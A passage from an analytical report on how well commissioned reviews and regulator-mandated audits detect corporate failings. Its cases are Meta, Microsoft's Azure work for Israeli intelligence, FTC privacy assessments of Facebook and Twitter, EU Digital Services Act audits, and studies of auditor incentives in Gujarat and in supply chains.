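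In its final update, Meta (2025) reported that it had "fully implemented" 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations, was still working on one and would take no further action on four. The 16 include four that Meta said it had already been doing before BSR's review and had previously counted under "no further action", so only 12 could have resulted from the review. Meta also counts a recommendation as complete when it has carried out only part of its commitment. For example, BSR asked for more staff and resources for the channels through which trusted outside groups report urgent problems, and Meta agreed to do this in part. It clarified the channels' scope and provided better tools, said that this had sped up responses "in line with the spirit of the recommendation", and marked the item complete.

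Meta still had not published how many posts governments had asked it to remove under Meta's own rules, although it had committed to do so in 2022. It also gave up on tracking how much hate speech targets particular groups, such as Jews or Muslims, citing limited resources. These unfinished items matter more than their number suggests, because without the figures an outsider can't easily tell whether the bias that BSR found has gone. Meta also stated in a footnote that publishing its response did not mean accepting any of BSR's findings.

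The renewed war in October 2023 was an early test of the changes. *Meta's Broken Promises*, a Human Rights Watch report published that December, covered 1,050 cases in which Facebook or Instagram had removed or suppressed posts during October and November. All but one involved peaceful support for Palestinians. In more than 300 cases, users couldn't appeal because the appeal system malfunctioned. Human Rights Watch blamed, among other things, Meta's rules on dangerous organisations, its heavy reliance on automated tools and its deference to government requests. BSR had made recommendations on all three a year earlier.

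The cases Human Rights Watch collected don't prove that the recommendations had failed, because it had publicly asked users to send examples and acknowledged that these might not reflect the overall pattern. They also can't show whether Meta treated pro-Israeli posts better. Meta replied that 1,000 examples were a tiny share of what people had posted about the war, and denied deliberately suppressing anyone.

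Meta did not launch a system for sending Arabic posts to moderators who understood the dialect until November 2024, more than two years after BSR recommended one. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in October 2023 that Meta's software for hiding hostile comments normally hid a comment if it calculated at least an 80% chance that the comment broke the rules, but that Meta had lowered this threshold to 25% for the Palestinian territories. Meanwhile, the company had not been using its new Hebrew software on Instagram comments because it lacked enough data. Meta may have lowered the threshold as an emergency measure, since hostile comments had surged. But a reviewer who relied on the list of completed recommendations would have missed both the lower threshold and the unused Hebrew software.

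### Microsoft's two reviews

Microsoft's terms of service forbid customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. By early 2025 employees and journalists were asking how the Israeli military was using Azure, the company's cloud service. In May Microsoft (2025) announced the results of an internal review and of additional fact-finding by an outside firm. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents, and found no evidence that anyone had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza or that Israel's defence ministry had broken the company's terms.

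Microsoft didn't name the firm or release its report, as TRT World's *Microsoft finally acknowledges supplying AI services to Israel* pointed out. It did disclose that its reviews could not cover what customers do with Microsoft software on their own servers or the parts of the ministry's work that run on other companies' clouds, because it can't see either. Despite these limits, Microsoft said it believed that it had kept its human-rights commitments in Israel and Gaza.

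On August 6 the *Guardian*, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was using Azure to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls. +972's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* drew on 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and a cache of leaked Microsoft documents. The documents suggested that by July Microsoft was storing 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio, in the Netherlands, though the journalists couldn't tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit's collection had helped plan airstrikes in Gaza.

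According to the documents, Microsoft's engineers had worked with the unit daily to build a separate area for it within Azure, and the company expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Microsoft replied that it had worked with the unit on cybersecurity and had never known the unit was storing civilians' calls. It added that the external review hadn't made it aware of this either. The army said Microsoft was not working with it on storing or processing data.

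The two blind spots that Microsoft disclosed in May don't explain why its first review missed this, because the calls were allegedly on Microsoft's own servers, not on the army's or a competitor's. Microsoft also does not read its customers' content during such an investigation, a limit that the May statement didn't mention. But the second review followed the same rule and still found evidence.

A better explanation is that the first review relied on the wrong people. Its May finding is understood to have rested on assurances from Microsoft's staff in Israel, according to Arab News, citing the *Guardian*. Senior executives in the US later began to doubt what those employees had told them. Some of the engineers on the project were themselves former members of Unit 8200. The Institute for Human Rights and Business, a think tank, wrote in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*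 that the review had cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least".

Microsoft began the second review on August 15 and hired Covington & Burling to conduct it, with technical help from a consulting firm. Brad Smith, the company's president, reported on the review in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to staff on September 25. He said that the reviewers had used Microsoft's business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages. They had found evidence supporting "elements" of the *Guardian*'s reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services.

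Billing and storage records for the Netherlands presumably already existed in May, but the first reviewers either didn't look at them or didn't recognise what they meant. A simple check would have been to compare how much storage the military used with what Israeli staff said it was for.

Microsoft has never explicitly said in public that the ministry broke its terms, but Davies and Abraham (2025) reported in *Israel/OPT* that the company told Israeli officials so. Smith also thanked the *Guardian* and acknowledged that its outside sources had information Microsoft couldn't access because of its privacy commitments. This admission weakens the argument that commissioned reviewers have access to more information than outsiders do.

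The two promises also partly conflict. Microsoft promises the public not to facilitate mass surveillance, and it promises customers not to look at their data, so it can't directly check whether it is keeping the first promise without breaking the second. It can still watch for warning signs, such as an intelligence agency that suddenly wants enough storage for millions of hours of audio. An auditor could test whether staff have instructions to report such signs and whether they follow them.

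Several human-rights groups soon called on Microsoft to suspend any other business that contributed to abuses by the Israeli authorities, in a letter published in Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025). In December, shareholders rejected a proposal to assess how well the company's human-rights due diligence worked, as The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) reported.

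Microsoft announced the end of the inquiry on June 4, 2026. It published its own short account rather than Covington's report. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the factual findings had not changed since September. The company is improving its checks before it signs national-security contracts and will periodically review its acceptable-use policies. It is also giving employees more guidance and a new channel for reporting concerns anonymously.

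The most interesting measure is a review of how Microsoft manages employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. Microsoft doesn't explain in its summary what had gone wrong or why the first review missed the evidence. But an employee with such a clearance may be legally barred from telling headquarters what a military customer is doing, in which case interviewing them would not have produced an honest answer.

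The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) noted that the summary also omits what the Israeli newspaper *Globes* had reported about Microsoft Israel. According to *Globes*, the subsidiary's head, Alon Haimovich, stepped down in May after an internal investigation into its work with the ministry, which examined whether the subsidiary was open enough with headquarters. Several managers from its governance division had reportedly left too.

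Withdrawing the services may not have helped the people under surveillance. After the August report, Unit 8200 appeared to move the data out of the Netherlands, and sources told the *Guardian* that it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. *Globes* reports that the ministry wants to renew its Microsoft contract at the end of 2026, on a smaller scale.

### How much does it matter that the client is in charge?

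Critics of commissioned reviews usually object that the client picks the question and edits the report. Editing is hard to prove, and often unnecessary because the client can publish its own summary instead of the full report, as Meta did with Foley Hoag's review and Microsoft did with Covington's. The choice of question is easier to see. Foley Hoag didn't examine the accusation of bias that had made Meta's conduct in India controversial, while WilmerHale examined Google's intentions.

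Microsoft describes both of its internal investigations as attorney-directed, and American companies can often keep such work out of court by claiming legal privilege. The privilege may encourage employees and executives to be frank, because their words are less likely to appear in a lawsuit. It also gives the company a strong reason not to publish the report, since publishing it could waive the privilege.

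Defenders reply that commissioned reviewers get documents nobody else gets. Without Meta's consent, BSR could not have compared the company's error rates in Arabic and Hebrew, and critics would still be relying on individual deleted posts as evidence. A company that had to publish everything might also choose not to commission a review. Private reviews can lead to improvements, so a publication requirement that discouraged reviews could leave users worse off.

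This reply is strongest for BSR's work on Israel and Palestine, where the Oversight Board had framed the question and asked for publication. Civil-rights groups had similarly influenced which subjects Murphy's audit covered. These two reviews were among the most critical, but a handful of cases can't prove that outside influence on the question produces tougher findings, because companies under heavy outside pressure may have had more to criticise. Still, letting affected groups help write the question takes little effort and removes the client's easiest way to avoid a bad answer.

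The defence that company-commissioned reviews benefit from privileged access largely fails in Microsoft's case. The first reviewers had permission to question dozens of employees, but leaked documents and sources in Israeli intelligence proved more informative. Privileged access is much less useful when interviewees can decide what the reviewer learns, and when the reviewer doesn't check their answers against records outside the interviewees' control.

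Critical findings from commissioned reviews also deserve more trust than favourable ones. A reviewer who depends on a client for fees has little reason to invent failings, and experiments in other industries suggest that who pays an auditor affects what it reports. Covington found evidence against Microsoft even though Microsoft was paying for the review. The "no evidence" statement in May served the company's interests and came without a named reviewer or a published method, so readers had little reason to rely on it even before August.

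## What have audits required by regulators found?

Regulators can force a company to accept an audit, whereas Microsoft could choose whether to commission a review of its work for the Israeli military. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has required audits of Google, Facebook and Twitter since 2011, and the EU now requires a yearly audit of every very large online platform. The results have depended heavily on what the auditor had to check. Facebook's first auditor approved its privacy controls during the years when a developer collected the data that ended up with the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Its second auditor worked under stricter rules and reported substantial weaknesses in its first assessment.

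### How the FTC's privacy assessments worked

In 2011, the FTC accused Facebook of telling users they could limit who saw their information while passing that information to outside app developers. Facebook settled, and the resulting 2012 order barred it from misrepresenting its privacy practices. The order also required Facebook to run a "comprehensive privacy program" and have an independent professional assess it every two years for 20 years. Google had accepted a similar order in 2011.

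David Vladeck, who then ran the FTC's consumer-protection bureau, said the auditors conducting these assessments would make sure the companies were "actually meeting the commitments laid out in their privacy policy". Gray (2018) read the public versions of the reports and concluded, in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, that the assessments were much weaker than Vladeck had described. Gray had worked at the FTC, and by 2018 she worked for DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes with Google.

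The accounting firm PwC assessed both companies using a method called attestation. At Facebook, managers first wrote a description of the privacy program. Facebook (2015) wrote to the FTC that this description contained nine "assertions", supported by 61 controls. PwC then tested the controls by questioning staff, watching them work and inspecting documents, and gave an opinion on whether the controls were effective, "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion".

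The weakness is in the description that managers write. If they assert that the company trains its staff on privacy, the assessor can sample employees, find a training certificate for each, and truthfully report that the control works. The assessor has no reason to check what app developers do with users' data after receiving it if managers assert nothing about it. As Gray pointed out, companies usually get into trouble with the FTC over problems they have overlooked, and managers can't write an assertion about a problem they haven't noticed.

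PwC assessed Google's privacy program on seven points, including whether the program was written down, whether employees worked on it, and whether Google adjusted it when its business changed. A company could meet all seven and still break most of its privacy promises. The evidence PwC accepted included a published privacy policy and a form for managers to fill in when a privacy problem arose.

Gray also listed what the reports seemed to leave out. PwC did not appear to have traced where users' data went inside or outside the companies, or to have collected the promises executives made in speeches and videos, outside the official privacy policy. Google's first assessment also covered a period in which the company had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking, for which it paid a $22.5 million penalty, but the public version doesn't mention the case. That version is heavily redacted,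 so some of this material may be in the redacted passages.

Hoofnagle (2016), a law professor at Berkeley, warned that few people know "assessment" is a technical term for something less intense than an audit. The two are easy to confuse because FTC staff themselves often called the assessments audits. An audit uses criteria fixed in advance, while an assessment certifies that a company meets a standard it set for itself, according to *Can FTC consent orders police privacy*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy staff.

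Gray accepted that a sufficiently detailed attestation would look very much like an audit. Facebook told the FTC that it had adopted as a benchmark an established set of privacy criteria written by the American accountants' institute, but Gray found that the assertions PwC tested bore no resemblance to those criteria.

A weak assessment can also do harm by giving a company a defence. In 2015, the FTC took action against LifeLock, an identity-protection company, over its data security. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented, arguing that the agency should not fault security that an outside assessor had approved.

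### Facebook's three favourable opinions

PwC assessed Facebook's program three times before the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in March 2018. Each time it concluded that the controls were effective.

| Report | Period covered | What happened in the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 180 days to February 11, 2013 | Facebook allegedly removed a warning that friends' apps could receive a user's data |
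| 2015 | Two years to February 11, 2015 | A quiz app collected the data later sold to Cambridge Analytica |
| 2017 | Two years to February 11, 2017 | Facebook learned of the sale |

The wording barely changed between the first report, by PwC (2013), and the third, by PwC (2017). Both concluded that the controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" that they protected users' privacy. The second report, by PwC (2015), covered the period when most of the damage occurred.

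The quiz app belonged to Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University. It took data from the people who installed it and, without the friends' knowledge, from their Facebook friends. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. According to Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018), the app collected the data in 2014, when Facebook still allowed apps to take information about friends, and Facebook discovered in late 2015 that Kogan had sold it. It is unclear whether Facebook told PwC about the sale.

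PwC could reasonably argue that its opinion was correct by the criteria it used. Facebook's rules permitted the collection, and although the sale broke those rules, it took place outside Facebook's systems. An assessor testing whether Facebook operated its 61 controls might have found all of them working that year.

But an auditor could have found a gap between one of Facebook's stated commitments and its operational guidance to developers. In April 2014 the company announced that it would stop letting developers collect data about users' friends. According to the FTC (2019), it separately told developers with existing apps that they could continue until April 2015, and some apps were still receiving the data in June 2018. Anyone who had read both the announcement and the message to developers in 2014 would have seen that they differed, but PwC was comparing Facebook's controls with Facebook's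 description of them.

The FTC also alleged that Facebook generally didn't screen developers before giving them data, and only required them to agree to its terms. When developers broke the terms, the FTC said, Facebook often based its response on whether it made money from them. To detect this, an auditor would have had to sample developers who had broken the terms and compare their punishments with their value to Facebook. If Facebook's managers had not asserted that they enforced the terms consistently, PwC would have had no such assertion to test.

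The FTC had noticed that the assessments were hard to interpret. Emails obtained by EPIC (2018), a privacy group whose complaint helped bring about the 2012 order, show that FTC staff thought PwC's 2015 report did not demonstrate how Facebook had dealt with the companies it bought. The staff asked for PwC to verify this in detail. PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, which it called "our client", and Facebook passed it on to the FTC. PwC explained that the assessment excluded companies Facebook owned but ran independently, except where they used Facebook's controls. FTC staff raised the same question about the 2017 report. Facebook answered at length, and PwC added a short letter confirming that Facebook's description was consistent with the report.

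The regulator had legal authority over Facebook and could have asked for PwC's evidence, but it had to write to the company twice to find out what the assessment covered.

### The 2019 settlement and the new assessor

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle the FTC's claims that it had violated the 2012 order. The settlement, which took effect in April 2020, also changed the assessor's job. The assessor had to gather its own facts, take samples and run tests, and could not rely "primarily" on management's assertions. Facebook had to give the assessor all relevant privacy information and could not mislead it. According to the FTC's fact sheet, the assessor would brief independent board members every quarter without management present, and only those members and the FTC could approve or remove the assessor. Facebook still proposed the candidate and paid for the assessor's work.

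Facebook chose Protiviti, a consulting firm, with the government's approval. Protiviti's first report was 230 pages long and covered the six months from October 2020 to April 2021. In its executive summary, Protiviti confirmed that it had not relied primarily on management's assertions. It used principles from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government body, so at least some of the criteria came from outside Facebook.

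The journalist Mike Swift obtained a redacted copy and reported in *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'* (2021) that Protiviti thought the program's structure was logical and "appropriately comprehensive", with the foundations in place. But Protiviti concluded that the gaps and weaknesses showed that "substantial additional work is required". One problem was that the central privacy team did not yet have fully developed standards of its own or enough oversight of the product teams.

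Facebook's public account was more positive than the assessor's. In *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, Protti (2021), the company's chief privacy officer for products, listed "opportunities for improvement" and called the recommendations normal for a young program of this complexity. He acknowledged that the assessor had to identify gaps but didn't repeat the assessor's conclusion that the program needed substantial additional work.

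Few outsiders could check his account, because Facebook and the FTC had redacted every specific weakness. According to Swift, a 2019 Supreme Court decision obliges the agency to accept a company's view of what is confidential unless the agency can show that the company doesn't treat the information as confidential. In one passage reproduced in MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*, the redactions hide how many documents Protiviti reviewed and what they were.

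The FTC used the report against the company, by then called Meta, in May 2023. Its *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* argued that the most serious deficiencies and the "sheer number" of gaps posed substantial risks to the public. It listed problems in areas including risk assessment, new product review, incident handling and data deletion. The FTC considered the weaknesses in Meta's oversight of outside developers especially significant because these had led to the 2019 case. The public version omits the number of gaps and nearly all the details.

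The FTC proposed to bar Meta from making money from the data of users under 18. It also wanted to stop Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy program had no material gaps. This would give the assessor far more power, but it would also give Meta a much stronger reason to pressure the assessor.

Meta's *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) called the move a political stunt. The company objected that the FTC was judging a 20-year program by its first six months, and had acted just before the assessor was due to report on the next two years. The assessor had already spent more than 200,000 hours on that report, about 100 times the hours spent on the AstraZeneca audit. Meta (2024) told the FTC that it had addressed all the findings from 2021 and that the 2023 assessment affirmed the program's design.

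Meta is right that a new program will have weaknesses, and a report that found none after six months would have been suspicious. The FTC and Meta each quoted the part of Protiviti's conclusion that suited them, and the public can't judge which part was more representative because the details are blacked out.

The FTC also accused Meta of two breaches. Children using its Messenger Kids app could join group chats with people their parents had not approved, despite a promise to the contrary. Some apps also kept receiving data about people who hadn't used them for 90 days, which Facebook had said it would prevent. Meta replied that both resulted from coding errors that it had found, fixed and reported itself.

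The dispute has since been about whether the FTC may reopen the settlement at all. In May 2025 an appeals court ruled that the trial court kept jurisdiction over enforcement of the settlement (Mealey's, *D.C. Circuit*, 2025). In April 2026 the government was still asking a judge to reject Meta's attempt to stop the proceedings (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening*, 2026). By then, almost five years had passed since Protiviti delivered its first report, and the changes the FTC based on it were still in litigation.

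### What Twitter's head of security said about its audits

In 2011, after hackers took over accounts including Barack Obama's, the FTC ordered Twitter to have a security program and an outside assessment every two years for ten years. In May 2022 the company paid $150 million because, between 2013 and 2019, it had asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts and then used them to target advertisements. Twitter had disclosed this itself in 2019, after several rounds of assessments.

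Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker also known as Mudge, ran security at Twitter from late 2020 until the company fired him in January 2022. That July he sent a complaint to the FTC, the Justice Department and the securities regulator. He alleged that Twitter had never complied with the 2011 order and had misled the FTC about it. He said about half the company's employees could access live systems and user data. He also alleged that Twitter had misled regulators about deleting the data of people who closed their accounts, and that it sometimes couldn't delete the data because it had lost track of it. That last allegation makes Gray's complaint that assessors didn't trace where data went look more serious.

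Zatko also alleged that Twitter had only a template for the standard secure software development procedure it was supposed to have introduced, and that roughly a tenth of projects used it. An assessor who only asked to see the procedure could have received a good document and missed the problem. Asking which of 30 randomly chosen projects used it would have revealed the problem the same day.

Zatko told a Senate committee in September 2022 that the FTC was letting companies "grade their own homework", and that the reviews he had seen relied heavily on interview questions, with little measurement. Twitter called his account a false narrative full of inaccuracies and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. Zatko had reason to be harsh after being fired, and no court has tested most of his claims. But his job had given him the best view of Twitter's security, and his description of the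 assessments resembles what Gray found when reading other companies' assessments.

In July 2023, after Elon Musk bought Twitter and renamed it X, the company asked a court to end or change its FTC order. It argued that the agency's staff had pressed the company's assessor, the accounting firm EY, to reach negative findings. An EY partner had testified that he felt the FTC was trying to influence the outcome before the work started. The government said it had only wanted a rigorous assessment, and a judge refused X's request that November. Still, the episode shows that a regulator, like a client, may want a particular finding. A regulator can set the criteria for an assessment, but if it also dictates the findings, the assessment is useless as independent evidence.

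### The EU's yearly audits

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates how online services moderate content, design their products and report on both. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each of them to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers most of the company's duties under the act, as well as any promises it has made under EU codes of conduct.

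Auditors get more access than Murphy or BSR could demand. The company must give them all relevant data, let them into its premises and answer their questions, and it must not try to influence them unduly. It must also publish the report within three months of receiving it, though it may remove confidential passages from the public version.

The company chooses its auditor, which can't have sold it related non-audit services in the previous year and can't do the audit for more than ten years in a row. In the first round of audits, published in late 2024, EY audited Meta and Google, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. Wikipedia used Holistic AI, a much smaller firm that specialises in algorithms. EY also audits the financial accounts of Meta and of Google's parent company. The act allows this because its restriction on non-audit services doesn't cover financial audits, but EY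 would risk losing a lot of business in a dispute with either company.

The European Commission set out the method in a delegated regulation, a detailed set of rules that supplements the act. Auditors must reach reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels. They give a separate conclusion of positive, positive with comments or negative on each duty. "Positive with comments" broadly means that the company complied but the auditors recommend improvements. The auditors then combine these conclusions into an overall opinion, which is negative if any conclusion is negative. If they can't examine something, they must explain why.

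This rule prevents a company from hiding one serious failure behind 40 good results. However, a company that published one report late would get the same overall opinion as a company that ignored half the act. Counting negative opinions from year to year is therefore a poor way to find out whether platforms are improving, and a reader needs the conclusions on individual duties instead.

The regulation doesn't entirely solve the problem that Gray identified either. Before the audit starts, the company gives the auditor a description of its controls and the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor can criticise these benchmarks, and the law sets the duties, so a platform can't leave a subject out. But where the law is vague, the company can suggest what compliance means.

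Article 14 requires a platform's terms of service to include information on the policies, procedures, measures and tools it uses to moderate content, including algorithms and human review. An auditor could test this by comparing the moderators' manual with the public terms. If this law had applied when Facebook lost track of its exception for discussing a prisoner's conditions, the company would have had trouble explaining why it had never told users about the exception. A company could still argue that "information on" its policies means a fair summary, not every instruction to moderators.

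Article 14 also requires platforms to enforce their terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard for users' fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. This is close to Principle 16(e) of the UN Guiding Principles, except that a breach can lead to a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Compliance is no easier to test. One auditor could check that moderators receive training on free expression and that users can appeal, and then report a positive conclusion. Another could compare error rates across languages, as BSR did with Arabic and Hebrew, find a bias that the first auditor missed, and report a negative conclusion about the same platform.

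### What the Commission found for itself

The Commission can investigate platforms directly, so its cases give some indication of what the audits add. It opened proceedings against X in December 2023, TikTok in February 2024 and Meta that April, months before the first audit reports appeared, so the audits can't have prompted these cases. The Commission relied on the companies' own published reports, their answers to its questions and its own analysis.

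In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, in its first decision that a company had broken the Digital Services Act. X had sold its blue "verified" badge to anybody who paid, without meaningfully checking who they were. Its public library of advertisements lacked required information, and the company obstructed researchers who wanted public data. The Commission had announced preliminary findings on all three points in July 2024, before FTI Consulting's first report was public. X has challenged the decision in court.

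In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram made it needlessly difficult to report illegal content, including child sexual abuse material, and that their appeal systems didn't let users explain themselves or supply evidence. It also found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay were addictive, and that the app's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. Both companies rejected the preliminary findings, which are accusations they can still answer.

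Most of these problems were visible from outside. Anyone could buy a badge on X, try to report a post on Facebook or dismiss a TikTok reminder. Internal records would help to show what the companies knew, but the difficult part was deciding what counted as a breach, such as how many steps a reporting form may have before it is no longer "easy to access". An auditor who accepts the platform's benchmark will confirm that the form meets it. The Commission has the authority to reject the benchmark, but an auditor who rejects it risks an argument with the client over a question that no court has settled.

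### Did the legal duty make audits better at finding gaps?

Facebook provides the best comparison because both of its FTC orders legally required assessments. Under the first order, PwC reported effective controls three times. Under the second, Protiviti reported substantial weaknesses in its first assessment. The legal duty can't explain this difference, since it applied under both orders. The second order added requirements that the assessor collect its own evidence, not base its conclusions mainly on management's claims, and explicitly look for gaps.

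Protiviti was also examining a program that Facebook had just rebuilt, which was bound to have more gaps than an old one. It started work after a $5 billion penalty and a worldwide scandal, when a clean report would not have seemed credible. A fairer comparison would have an assessor review PwC's 2015 evidence under the 2019 rules, but nobody has done that.

How the known violations came to light is another reason not to rely on the duty alone. Journalists and a whistleblower exposed Cambridge Analytica. Twitter disclosed its misuse of phone numbers, Meta says it found its own coding errors, and Zatko went to the authorities after losing his job. None of these cases is known to have started with an assessor's report. This may partly reflect secrecy, since an assessor could have found problems that the companies fixed quietly and the FTC redacted. But the assessors had years to find some of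 the largest problems, and PwC's public opinions contained no hint of them.

Audits required by regulators have one clear advantage over reviews that companies commission themselves. After its India review, Meta could publish a few pages of its own and do nothing more. But Facebook could not cancel the assessment after Protiviti criticised it, or keep the full report from the FTC. Protiviti's findings then became evidence in a case that Meta was still fighting in 2026.

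## Why do auditors miss gaps or leave them out of their reports?

Facebook's two sets of privacy assessments differed in too many ways to show which change mattered most, but other industries offer better evidence. In an experiment with factories in India, auditors often reported pollution as legal when it wasn't. Most of this false reporting stopped under a new system in which factories no longer chose or paid their auditors. A study of nearly 17,000 factory audits worldwide found that the number of violations recorded depends partly on who pays for the audit, who carries it out and how much training the auditors have.

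### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays an audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Under the formal safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

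*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the audit reports unreliable. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants paid only about 24,000 (roughly $480), so auditors were probably skipping some measurements and making up the numbers.

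Working with the regulator, the economists took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly moved about half of them to a new system for two years. It had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
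4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched these "backchecks". The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also checked some plants that had stayed in the old system. Auditors in that system had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. The backchecks found 59% of the plants over the limit and only 19% in that band. By reporting a number just under the limit, an auditor can please the client without attracting attention.

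Across all pollutants, backchecks in the old system found 56% of readings within the limit, while auditors reported about 85%. At least a third of the auditors' passes were therefore wrong. The new system cut false passes by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so they evidently knew how to do an honest audit and did so when they had an incentive to.

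Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This makes sense because the regulator usually threatened to close plants that exceeded a limit more than tenfold, or cut off their electricity, but rarely did so to plants slightly over the limit. The average reduction also depends on a few very dirty plants in the old system. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks it to about 0.11, although the economists had good reasons to think those readings were real.

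Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts only as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but every auditor in the new system got it at the same time. The parts also seem to depend on each other. An assigned auditor can still take a bribe if nobody checks the readings, and checks do little if auditors can still win clients through a reputation for leniency.

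Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. For technology companies, the main difficulty is the backcheck. A second team could re-judge a random sample of an auditor's moderation cases, just as an engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later, but it would be much harder to backcheck an opinion on whether a rulebook "reflects" a commitment to equality. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms to assign, while few firms could audit Google. The economists suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's business.

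### Which auditors record more violations?

Brands that buy clothes, toys and electronics from foreign suppliers often send auditors to check working conditions. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed the records of one of the world's largest supply-chain auditing firms, covering 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Every factory had at least two audits, so audits of the same factory could be compared.

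Factory auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier rather than the buyer paid for the audit, and when someone on the team had audited the factory before. All-male teams and teams with less experience or training also recorded fewer.

A returning auditor may look for the same problems as last time, or may have become friendly with the managers. Experienced auditors know, for example, how to detect child labour when no children are present. Auditors interviewed by Short and colleagues said that many of the factories had mostly female workers, who talked more openly to female auditors.

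This is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because nobody revisited the factories to check the auditors' findings. A longer list of violations might come from a more observant auditor or a fussier one. Factories may also improve between visits, although the researchers adjusted for whether an audit was the factory's first, second or later one. The finding on payment is the most convincing because it agrees with the Gujarat experiment, which did include such checks.

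### Who uncovers wrongdoing?

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the alleged fraud. In 152 cases, it was someone other than the company's management or board.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
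|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | About 14% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Media | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Private lawyers | 3% |

When the economists gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24% and the auditors' fell to 7%. Auditors may do better than this suggests, since the data leave out frauds that they prevented or made companies correct privately. Still, auditors exposed fewer frauds than journalists did, despite having inside access and a legal duty to examine the accounts.

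Exposed cases also can't show how many frauds go undetected. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimated that number using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. About a fifth of large American companies had used Andersen. After the Enron scandal, these companies had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors examined them unusually closely.

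Suppose a share *F* of companies were already committing fraud before the scandal, and normal scrutiny exposes a fraction *d* of them. The share of ordinary companies exposed is then *dF*. Extra scrutiny exposes a higher fraction, *e*, so the share of former Andersen clients exposed is *eF*. Dividing the first share by the second gives *d*/*e*. Since *e* can't be more than 1, *d* can't be more than *d*/*e*.

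The best estimate of the ratio was one-third, with a range of 24% to 45%, so at least two-thirds of frauds probably go undetected in normal times. The economists also estimated that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. The method assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, which earlier research supports. If they were more dishonest, the estimate exaggerates how much fraud goes undetected. The estimates also concern alleged fraud, because the companies settled before any court decided whether they had intended to deceive.

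*Fraud Power Laws*, a more recent study, cites research estimating that 10% to 22% of companies misreport each year. It also finds that the largest fifth of detected income overstatements account for 92% of the total amount overstated. An auditor could therefore miss most of the overstated income even after catching most of the misstatements.

The two-thirds figure doesn't apply directly to broken ethical promises, which are often legal and much harder to define. The ranking of detectors probably applies better, since it fits the record at Meta, Twitter and Microsoft, where journalists, employees and leaked documents exposed many of the largest known gaps.

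### Causes and remedies

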